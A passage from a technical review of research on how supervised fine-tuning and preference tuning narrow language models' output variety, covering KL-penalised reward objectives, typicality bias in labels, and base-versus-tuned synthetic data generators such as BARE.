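This advice is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the number of generators. The two datasets also differ in content, since Instruct's included function calls and no reasoning traces. More importantly, Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of its variety, rather than from the base model. The −38% is therefore a partial recovery. It shows that broader data can restore some variety to a model that has become narrow, but it doesn't measure how much variety the same data would have removed from the base model.

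The recovery also didn't last, and after DPO and reinforcement learning Instruct ended up slightly below Think. For someone choosing a generator from this family, the SFT-only version of Instruct may be more useful than the finished one, because it kept 62% of the base model's variety instead of 34%. In West and Potts's tests, too, the SFT version was usually the closest to the base model. But Think's results are a reason not to assume that SFT generally preserves variety.

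Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were alike because it reasons in writing first. They gave it an empty reasoning block so that it answered at once. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights. Their scores for summaries fit this less well, because embedding distance roughly doubled on all three summary tasks, in one case from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. At least some of the summaries also got much worse, so part of the extra variety probably came from bad summaries. On most other tasks the scores barely changed.

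RL-Zero seems to preserve variety, but it gained little in quality. Its versions got 50–61% of grade-school maths problems right on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The amount of variety lost may depend on the reward. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while one of the two versions trained on code kept 88%. The other code version, which trained for longer, kept more on most tasks.

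### Did tuning remove only mistakes?

A base model's variety may be mostly variety of errors, in which case losing it is a good thing. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured how far variety fell among all 16 responses, then among the correct ones alone. For example, if it fell by 0.10 among all responses and by 0.06 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss would be narrowing among correct answers and the rest would be the removal of mistakes.

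The results varied widely:

- **Following instructions.** On IFEval, whose prompts set constraints that a program can check, 83% of the loss was genuine narrowing.
- **Maths.** On three sets of problems the figure was 57–64%.
- **Code.** It was 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another set.

So the objection is largely right for code but largely wrong for instruction following. IFEval is probably the closest of the six to ordinary alignment data, because its prompts allow many different good responses.

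These percentages are rough. Four of the six benchmarks overlap noticeably with Olmo 3's training data, and a model that has memorised a solution tends to repeat it. On the other two, MBPP and the grade-school maths problems, the lost variety is also a mixture of removed mistakes and genuine narrowing. The result for code also depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues found more narrowing when they compared the structure of correct programs than when they used text embeddings, though the figures they quote for Think and for the base model come from different benchmarks.

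The maths results also suggest that the base model's main weakness is reliability. It solved only 56% of the grade-school problems on a single attempt, but like the tuned models, it found at least one correct answer to nearly all of them in 16 attempts. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised its accuracy by 24 percentage points. Think gained 0.4 points from the same method because its 16 answers were nearly identical. A developer who can check answers or take a vote can therefore get correct data from a base model by using more computation.

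Voting isn't always a safe filter. It made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Some of the steepest losses occurred on contested questions, which have no answer key. Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from PRISM to test whether tuning imposes a single perspective, and Think and Instruct each lost about 78% of the base model's variety on them. A judge model chose the tuned models' responses over the base model's in more than 80% of comparisons, so some of the lost variety was presumably poor writing.

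Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the responses still disagreed with each other, using a classifier that detects whether one text implies or contradicts another. Think's responses to PRISM still contradicted each other on balance, while Instruct's no longer did. Think's responses may still express several points of view, or they may only be inconsistent, and the measure can't distinguish the two. A developer generating alignment data on moral or political questions would have to read a sample to see which positions are missing.

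### Variety among good outputs

The best case for tuned generators comes from Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They propose counting only outputs that are both valid and different in meaning. For K outputs,

$$\mathrm{effective\ diversity} = \frac{\mathrm{number\ of\ distinct\ valid\ outputs}}{K}.$$

Suppose a base model and a tuned model each write 32 programs, and the score is the share of the 32 that work and do different things. If 10 of the base model's programs work and all 10 do different things, it scores 31%. If 28 of the tuned model's programs work but do only 14 different things, it scores 44%, even though half of its working programs are duplicates.

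Shypula and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families on 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt described an input format and asked for any function that would process it. They ran 32 programs per prompt and counted a program as valid if it returned something on every test input without an error. Two programs counted as the same if all their outputs matched. Comparing outputs this way avoids having one language model judge another.

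Shypula and colleagues found that the base models were the most varied by embedding distance. However, all the tuning methods produced higher effective diversity than the base models, and reinforcement learning produced more than SFT. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, but their effective diversity was still higher because many more of their programs worked.

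Which comparison matters more depends on how hard it is to filter out bad outputs. If a developer can discard them easily, as with code that fails to run, a low success rate only means more sampling, and variety among the valid outputs matters more. If people or an expensive judge model must filter the outputs, the success rate matters a great deal. Shypula and colleagues report the comparison among valid programs for SFT and preference-tuned models but not for base models, so their results don't establish how a well-filtered base model would do.

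They also tested stories, using 100 writing prompts. Here GPT-4.1 mini judged the quality q of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair was

$$q_1 \, q_2 \, (1 - \mathrm{similarity}).$$

The table shows the Llama 3.1 results, multiplied by 100, for a prompt without examples. Variety is the judge's score before any adjustment for quality.

| Model | Quality (8B / 70B) | Variety (8B / 70B) | Combined score (8B / 70B) |
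|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 / 56.1 | 69.7 / 59.9 | 9.9 / 18.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | 58.6 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 56.8 | 19.8 / 22.8 |
| Tülu, DPO | 88.8 / 90.2 | 30.7 / 24.9 | 18.1 / 17.9 |
| Tülu, full | 90.7 / 92.0 | 24.8 / 21.2 | 19.0 / 16.0 |
| Llama Instruct | 37.3 / 69.4 | 47.9 / 29.1 | 6.0 / 11.3 |

SFT improved quality a lot and reduced variety only slightly. DPO improved quality further but cut variety by about half. At 8B, all three Tülu versions roughly doubled the base model's combined score. At 70B, only the SFT version clearly beat the base model.

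Shypula and colleagues conclude that preference-tuned models beat both base and SFT models on this measure. The raw story scores only weakly support the claim about SFT. The DPO model beat the SFT model it came from in six of twelve comparisons, which covered both Llama generations, both sizes and three kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 Instruct, also a preference-tuned model, scored below its base model in all six of its comparisons. The ranking also changes with the prompt. When the prompt included two examples, the 70B base model dropped to 10.1 and the full Tülu model rose to 18.6.

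The formula favours quality because it multiplies in the quality ratings of both stories. Two stories rated 0.9 get nine times as much credit as two rated 0.3, so a model that wrote the weaker stories would score lower even with three times the variety. That weighting may be right for a dataset that nobody will filter, but it probably undervalues the base model for one that will be filtered.

A generator also doesn't have to be large to produce many different programs. Shypula and colleagues found that small models, some with only about 500 million parameters, often produced the most distinct valid programs per parameter. They drew only 32 samples per prompt, though, and with more samples a small model may start repeating programs sooner than a large one.

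### Similarity across companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that combining tuned models from several companies, which relies on each model being narrow in its own way, would add less variety than a developer might hope. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 responses from each model to each request.

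Jiang and colleagues found that for 79% of requests, the average cosine similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. The study does not settle the cause. Tuning is one possibility, along with shared pretraining data and training on other models' output.

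The same study also collected 25 human judgments for each response or pair of responses. Scores from reward models (the scoring models used in RLHF) and from judge models matched the human averages less well when responses were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. This is a problem for preference data because these models' labels may express a clear preference where people have none.

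A reanalysis has since weakened the evidence for convergence. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired responses, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference for the scale, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original data, pairs of responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

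Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, compared with 90.2% of responses from 43 of the models in the original study. Many other metaphors appeared, but rarely. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most requests should give less extreme results.

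Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models' frequent use of that metaphor might partly reflect human writing. Comparisons with base models show how far tuning moves a model from where it started, but without human data they don't show how much of the original variety a good dataset should keep.

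## Why does tuning narrow a model's output?

Tuning narrows a model's output for several reasons, only some of which are inherent in the training objective. Reward training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in probability. The labels add to the narrowing, because annotators tend to favour familiar text and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can also narrow a model's output, even without a reward.

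### The target of reward training

In RLHF, the language model trains to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the old probability of answer y, π(y) the new one and r(y) the reward. Training then maximises

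$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model, which is usually the SFT version. This step therefore starts from whatever variety remains after SFT.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

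where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is π = π\*.

Suppose the old model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, each drop of 0.1 in reward divides an answer's weight by e, about 2.7. The relative weights become 0.5, 0.110 and 0.027, and dividing them by their sum gives the new probabilities, 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The last column of the table is the effective number of answers, which equals the Vendi score if the three answers have nothing in common.

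| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 2.72 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.87 |
| β = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The table helps to reconcile two papers that seem to disagree, because each is right for different values of β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. It credits the KL penalty with preventing this collapse, and interprets the old model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement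 Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) replies that the penalised objective often has a collapsed target too, and that with a β such as 0.001 effectively one solution remains.

The formula doesn't always narrow the output. If the rewards in the example were reversed, so that the rarest answer scored 1.0, β = 0.1 would give probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the effective number would barely change. If all three rewards were equal, the probabilities wouldn't change at any β. So the output narrows most when the answers that were already most likely also get the highest rewards.

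### Annotators' preference for familiar text

There is some evidence that it usually does agree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators favour text that is familiar and predictable, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the old model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward, leaving aside a noise term, as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y).$$

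Putting this into the solution above gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Where several answers are equally good, the second factor cancels and training raises the old distribution to a power greater than 1. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.1, the power is 2.5, and three equally good answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 shift to about 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07. The bias matters most for requests with many good answers, such as jokes and stories, because it acts as a tiebreaker.

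Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response with the higher probability under a base model was also rated more helpful. It tended to be, with an estimated α of 0.57 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 for GLM 4.5. The chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater for a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival than for a response one standard deviation less typical. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 54–62% of the time. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so the bias may not be limited to people.

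This is good evidence that preference labels favour typical text, but weaker evidence about how much they narrow a model's output. Of two equally correct responses, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of the measured bias could be a legitimate preference. The estimates of α also use the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula would not give the power for a real model.

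Raising a distribution to a power can also improve a model's answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sampled from base models in a way that approximates such a power, with no further training. The results nearly matched those of reinforcement learning on single attempts at maths problems and were better over many attempts. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that the gain depends on whether a model's most probable answers are also the good ones. This is often true in maths, but there is much less reason to expect it on a contested moral question, where sharpening would mostly amplify the majority view in the training text.

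### Why raising the temperature doesn't undo it

A temperature of 2.5 raises probabilities to the power 1/2.5, so applying it to whole answers would exactly reverse a power of 2.5 and restore 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But ordinary temperature sampling adjusts the probabilities separately at each token. Karan and Du call it a common misconception that this is equivalent to adjusting the probabilities of whole answers.

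Suppose answer A starts with one word, while B and C share a different first word. In the sharpened model, these first words have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. A temperature of 2.5 changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, but both were 0.50 in the old model. At the next word, the temperature restores the 60/40 split between B and C. The final probabilities of A, B and C are 0.60, 0.24 and 0.16, so A is still too common.

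*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the general case. If p is the model's distribution, token-level sampling at temperature T produces answer y with probability

$$\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\prod_t Z_t},$$

where Z_t makes the probabilities at step t add up to 1. Each Z_t depends on the words so far, so the denominator differs between answers. A temperature over whole answers would divide all of them by the same constant.

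Tomihari and Sato calculate the size of the gap. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power reduces an opening more if its probability is spread over many different continuations, because each continuation then has a small probability, which shrinks proportionally more. Token-level temperature uses only the opening's total probability, so it doesn't make up for this extra loss. The openings that stay too rare are therefore the ones that lead to the most variety, which is a problem for anyone generating a dataset. This doesn't happen when the answer is a single letter, as in the multiple-choice tests where a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model.

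Some tuned models favor one option so strongly that no practical sampling temperature can even out their output, even when the answer is one token. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even spread over several options, and found that more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some prompts the gap in log-probability was above 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

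### Reward models' preference for confidence

Labels can make a model sound too sure as well as too uniform. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 appended and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the worse response had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

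Leng and colleagues also used a set of common-sense questions to compare SFT models with versions that had gone through preference tuning. The SFT models gave a range of confidence levels, while the versions tuned with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones.

The best evidence that the reward model is responsible for poor calibration is that changing it improves calibration. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then used it for PPO. The resulting model was better calibrated than one trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. On grade-school maths, Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error was 6.44 percentage points lower than with standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

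The test doesn't directly show how reward models treat hedging in normal prose, because appended scores are artificial and rarely appear in ordinary preference data. If reward models favour a confident tone even slightly, the formula for the optimum predicts a large effect. With β = 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.1 for confident wording multiplies the odds of that wording by 2.7, so a model that used to hedge in half its answers would hedge in 27% of them.

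### Reward without a penalty

Some recipes drop the KL penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the final reinforcement learning step for Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models has none. Without the penalty, the objective is the expected reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, so in principle the model could keep producing all of them.

In practice the learning process favours whichever answer is already ahead, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show. In an idealised model of training, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, the ratio between two outcomes changes at the rate

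$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The probabilities appear on the right because a model learns from an answer only when it samples that answer, so common answers receive more updates. If the three answers from before earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. But A's update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so A's lead over B grows although they are equally good. A then becomes more common, which makes its next update larger.

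Sinha and colleagues say that this happens even when rewards are equal. But in their equation, equal rewards make every advantage zero, so the model's probabilities don't change. The loop runs only if at least one answer has a lower reward, and it slows as the model gives that answer less often.

They show the effect in a grid where two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. A model trained with GRPO found both early on but ended up almost always going to the first. Their remedy is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch of samples. They tested it on language models with HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems whose valid answers are all known. The share of valid answers that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal problems, from 32% to 90% on 3D reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% on Boolean logic.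 All the runs included a KL penalty, so the penalty alone had not prevented the narrowing.

Results from Olmo 3 suggest that the effect can be small in an ordinary training run. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty slightly increased Think's average variety and slightly reduced Instruct's. But the loss was much larger on some tasks. On grade-school maths, Karouzos and colleagues found that this step alone reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. The equation describes the result that training moves towards, and many runs stop well before reaching it.

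### Imitation and DPO

SFT trains a model to match its data rather than to maximize a reward, so a model trained on narrow data learns to produce narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT isn't inherently biased towards collapse. The output can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can bring it closer in either case.

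This fits what happened to Olmo 3. SFT on reasoning traces from two generators removed most of the Think model's variety, and further SFT on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the loss. The format of the data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found rigid chat templates, the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation, restrict a model's creativity.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it has the same optimum as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues start from a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference in reward:

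$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) then replaces each reward with β log(π/π₀) + β log Z, as in the derivation above. The Z terms cancel, leaving a loss that trains the language model directly on the labels. Any bias in the labels therefore reaches the model just as it would through a reward model. One of the models that showed the preference for confidence in Leng and colleagues' tests was a DPO model, which can score responses as a reward model does.

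The same equations explain the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues described. If 70% of people prefer answer 1, the difference in reward is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Tuning multiplies the old odds by the exponential of this difference divided by β. At β = 0.1, that is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. If the old model gave the two answers equally often, the new one gives the preferred answer 99.98% of the time. It would match the 70% only at β = 1. The labels in this example are all correct, and the concentration comes entirely from the small β. If the dataset contains only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows, so training may push the gap beyond what even a 70% preference implies at that β.

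DPO's gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently misranks. Since the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities, the model can also reduce it mainly by making the rejected response less likely. Karouzos and colleagues cite work showing that DPO's gradients are unbalanced in this way, and that probability can shift to unintended responses. A rejected response is often acceptable but second best, so suppressing it may remove variety that a dataset builder would want to keep.

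### Inherent causes and choices

The objective makes the optimal model weight answers exponentially by reward, but developers control the strength of this effect when they set β and the scale of the reward. A larger β preserves more variety but sacrifices some reward. It can't make a good but rare answer more common relative to an equally good one that the old model favoured, because tuning doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards.

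To do that, developers have to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give extra reward to good answers that had a low probability under the old model. With β = 0.1 and equal rewards, a bonus of only 0.05 for B and 0.09 for C would make the three answers in the example equally likely. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, so mode collapse results from the usual objective and not from reinforcement learning in general.

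Biased labels are a separate problem. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the effects of typicality bias and annotator disagreement persist as preference data grows. Developers therefore need different labels or a corrected reward model. For SFT, the choice of data matters most.

The main cause varies by model. Olmo 3 Think lost nearly all of its variety at SFT, before it saw any preference labels or rewards, so the SFT data was probably responsible. In the Tülu 3 stories, SFT did little damage, but DPO cut variety by about half. The results don't show how much of that drop came from the preference labels and how much from β.

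Typicality bias could also help explain why tuned models from different companies give similar answers. Their base models learned from overlapping text and probably share many of their most likely answers, and raising each distribution to a power would make those answers even more likely. If so, a developer who combines several tuned generators would still tend to miss the same rare answers.

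## Does training data from a base model beat data from a tuned one?

Training data from a base model does not reliably beat data from a tuned one. In direct comparisons, student models trained on a base model's data did better on some tasks and worse on others, and many of the base model's responses were unusable. Having a base model write rough drafts and a tuned model correct them has worked better. Nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, code, question answering and text classification, not from alignment data.

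### What tuning adds to a generator

A generator has to write the kind of text the developer specified, keep to the format, get the answer right and then stop. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) measured how much tuning helps a model do this when it generates instruction data. They showed a model three example tasks and had it write a fourth, then had a model write the answer in a separate step. They tried the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a tuned version, for each step, and trained an 11-billion-parameter student on 2,000 examples from each combination.

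The student scored 48.7 on a validation set of other tasks when the tuned model wrote both the tasks and the answers in its training data. When the base model wrote the tasks instead, the score fell to 44.2, a small loss, since using one of the five sets of example tasks lowered the score by about as much. When the base model wrote the answers too, the data was nearly useless, and the student scored 4.1.

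The score of 4.1 probably understates GPT-3's ability. Its answers often started correctly but then continued into repetition or tangents instead of stopping. Honovich and colleagues suggest that post-processing might fix this, but they didn't try it. Tuning didn't guarantee clean data either. Of 200 examples that text-davinci-002 wrote, only 56.5% were correct in every part.

Recent models show a similar difference. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) generated question-and-answer pairs about mobile network faults for Ericsson. They compared a base model (Qwen3 14B), a tuned model (Qwen3 8B) and a combination in which the tuned model rewrote the base model's drafts. They gave each generator relevant passages from technical documents and a few examples. A judge model then discarded pairs if the documents didn't support them, if the question couldn't be answered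 from the documents, or if they lacked specific technical terms. The team repeated the test with questions about mobile network standards.

| | Base | Tuned | Base drafts, tuned revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, usable pairs | 3.4% | 76.9% | 33.6% |
| Troubleshooting, similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Standards, usable pairs | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| Standards, similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

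To get 1,000 usable pairs at the troubleshooting rates, a developer would have to generate about 1,300 with the tuned model, 3,000 with the combination or 30,000 with the base model. The base model was larger than the tuned one, so size doesn't explain its failures. But on the standards questions, the tuned model had only a small advantage over the base model, and the combination produced the most usable pairs, with as much variety as the base model.

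These percentages may overstate how well the tuned model did, because Qwen3 8B was also the judge and may have rated its own writing too highly. Shi and colleagues also didn't train a student model on the data, so their results show how much text passed the filter but not how useful it is.

### A base model drafts, a tuned model revises

The combination comes from *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed comparison of base and tuned generators so far. BARE stands for Base-Refine. In the first step, a base model is given three real examples, each between start and end markers, and continues with a new one. The end marker lets the software cut the text there, which solves GPT-3's stopping problem.

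In the second step, a tuned model receives one draft at a time. It is told to correct errors, remove ambiguity and match the style of the examples without changing the theme. One draft contained the question of how many buses a school needs for 45 pupils if each bus holds 23. The base model's answer was to rent one bus and send the other 22 pupils in the school's van. The tuned model specified in the question that the school has no van, and changed the answer to two buses.

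Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 grade-school maths problems with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 with the tuned version, then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair in each set. The base model's problems were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.313 against 0.421, even though the tuned model was sampled at a higher temperature. The base model's drafts were about as varied after revision, at 0.305. Its emails (0.350 against 0.450) and newsgroup posts (0.162 against 0.256) were also more varied than the tuned model's.

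On a coding task, however, the base model's texts were more alike than the tuned model's (0.468 against 0.389). The task was to write problems about predicting a program's output. Zhu and colleagues found that the base model was repeating phrases from the three examples it was given. A base model may copy its examples when it has only a few.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to get more variety from a tuned model, GPT-4o, by changing the prompt. For maths, the best method was having the model answer as a series of different personas, which lowered the similarity to 0.308, slightly below the base model's. But they judged that the personas mostly changed the story around each problem rather than the problem itself. Asking for several problems in one response gave a similarity of 0.347, and asking for each new problem to differ from the previous ones gave 0.398.

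The quality score is the share of cases in which a strong judge model failed to pick out a generated text mixed with three real ones. The tuned 70B model scored higher than the base model on five of the six tasks, including medical questions (73% to 31%) and maths (51% to 44%). Revision raised the base model's maths score to 54%.

A judge guessing at random would fail this test 75% of the time, but several models' scores, which measure how often the judge failed, were well above that, up to 93%. Zhu and colleagues explain that real datasets contain unusual examples, which the judge mistakes for generated ones, while a very typical generated text looks real. So a model's score partly reflects how typical its texts are, and a model with poor coverage can still score high.

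### Results for the student

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small student model, the tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 1,000 maths problems from each source. They tested it on 500 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems.

| Source of the training problems | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 21.8% |
| Tuned 70B | 17.8% |
| Base 70B | 22.4% |
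| GPT-4o | 22.4% |
| People (the official training set) | 26.6% |
| Base 70B, revised by tuned 70B | 29.8% |
| Base 8B, revised by GPT-4o | 32.8% |
| Base 70B, revised by GPT-4o | 35.8% |

The student scored 22.4% when trained on the base model's data and 17.8% when trained on the tuned 70B model's, but this 4.6-point gap is weak evidence that the base model's data is better. The student was hardly better than it had been without any training, and with 500 questions the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. One appendix table gives 22.4% for the tuned model too, which would make it a tie, but that is probably an error because the paper reports 17.8% everywhere else.

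The gains from revised drafts are much larger. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether revision helps just as much when a tuned model writes the drafts. When the tuned 70B model revised its own drafts, the student reached 25.4%, compared with 29.8% when it revised base drafts. When GPT-4o did the revising, the student reached 30.8% with tuned drafts and 35.8% with base drafts.

Drafting with a base model instead of a tuned one therefore added 4 to 5 points. Revision added more, at least when GPT-4o did it, raising the result for tuned drafts from 17.8% to 30.8%. A developer who can make only one change to a pipeline should probably add a strong reviser rather than switch to a base model.

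The same test supports the view that variety has to enter at the first step. Revision left the similarity of the tuned model's drafts at 0.42, whichever model revised them. But embedding similarity mostly reflects a text's topic, so it can't show whether GPT-4o replaced the base model's range of voices with its own. That would matter little for maths problems but a great deal for responses that a student model will imitate.

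### How far the result carries

The maths result is unusually favourable to base models. The table below shows the student's score on all six tasks, with each model family used on its own. "Revised drafts" means that the base and tuned models of the same size worked together. Scores are accuracy for every task except spam, which uses F1, a measure that combines the share of spam emails the student catches with how often it is right when it flags one. The tuned 8B model's maths problems were too incoherent to use.

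| Task | Tuned (8B / 70B) | Base (8B / 70B) | Revised drafts (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions | 49 / 55 | 50 / 53 | 58 / 54 |
| Medical questions | 72 / 73 | 68 / 73 | 73 / 79 |
| Maths | none / 17.8 | 19.2 / 22.4 | 24.8 / 29.8 |
| Predicting code output | 20.6 / 26.0 | 24.9 / 24.4 | 28.1 / 25.6 |
| Spam detection | 75.3 / 84.8 | 79.0 / 81.9 | 87.2 / 77.1 |
| Sorting newsgroup posts | 26 / 30 | 41 / 29 | 40 / 49 |

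At 70B, the base model beat the tuned model only on maths. The two tied on medical questions, and the tuned model was slightly ahead on the other four tasks. At 8B, the base model did better on four of the five tasks where the two can be compared. Revised drafts beat the tuned model alone on all five of those tasks at 8B, but on only three of six at 70B.

A more capable tuned model may gain less from a base model's drafts. Zhu and colleagues instead blame the reviser, because a model that writes good data isn't necessarily good at improving someone else's. Using GPT-4o to revise the 70B drafts helped on several tasks, but on medical questions it scored 63%, against 73% for the same model's unrevised data. The tests on Wikipedia and medical questions used only 100 questions each, which gives a standard error of four or five points per score, so most of the small differences in those two rows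 could be due to chance.

The number of seed examples also matters. BARE was designed for settings with only three, where a tuned model has little to vary. When Zhu and colleagues drew the three examples in each prompt from a larger pool, the result from the tuned model's maths data rose from 17.8% to 28.4% at the next pool size they tried. With pools of about 100 or more examples, the tuned model alone did roughly as well as BARE, and at 3,000 both reached 33.4%.

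Many alignment projects start with more than 100 examples. Self-Instruct, for instance, had 175 seed tasks. If a tuned model matches a base model once it has 100 seeds, whatever the size of the dataset, base drafts would add little for such projects. But 100 was also 10% of the 1,000 problems generated. If the threshold grows in proportion to the dataset, a million-example dataset would need 100,000 seeds before a tuned model matched a base model. Zhu and colleagues do not establish which is true.

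Revised drafts still came first in tests on two tasks with larger datasets of 10,000 examples from the 8B models. Students trained on them scored 23.3% on code, compared with 18.1% for the tuned model's data and 19.2% for the base model's. On medical questions, the scores were 65.8% for revised drafts, 64.5% for tuned and 51.2% for base. All six scores were lower than with 1,000 examples, though the students also trained for two passes through the data rather than four. On medical questions, the base model's unrevised data left the student slightly worse than no training.

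Every student in these tests was either a tuned Llama model of 1 or 8 billion parameters or a small text classifier. Zhu and colleagues measured only the students' accuracy, so their results don't show whether base drafts improve the students' calibration or the variety of their output.

### Realistic text and useful text

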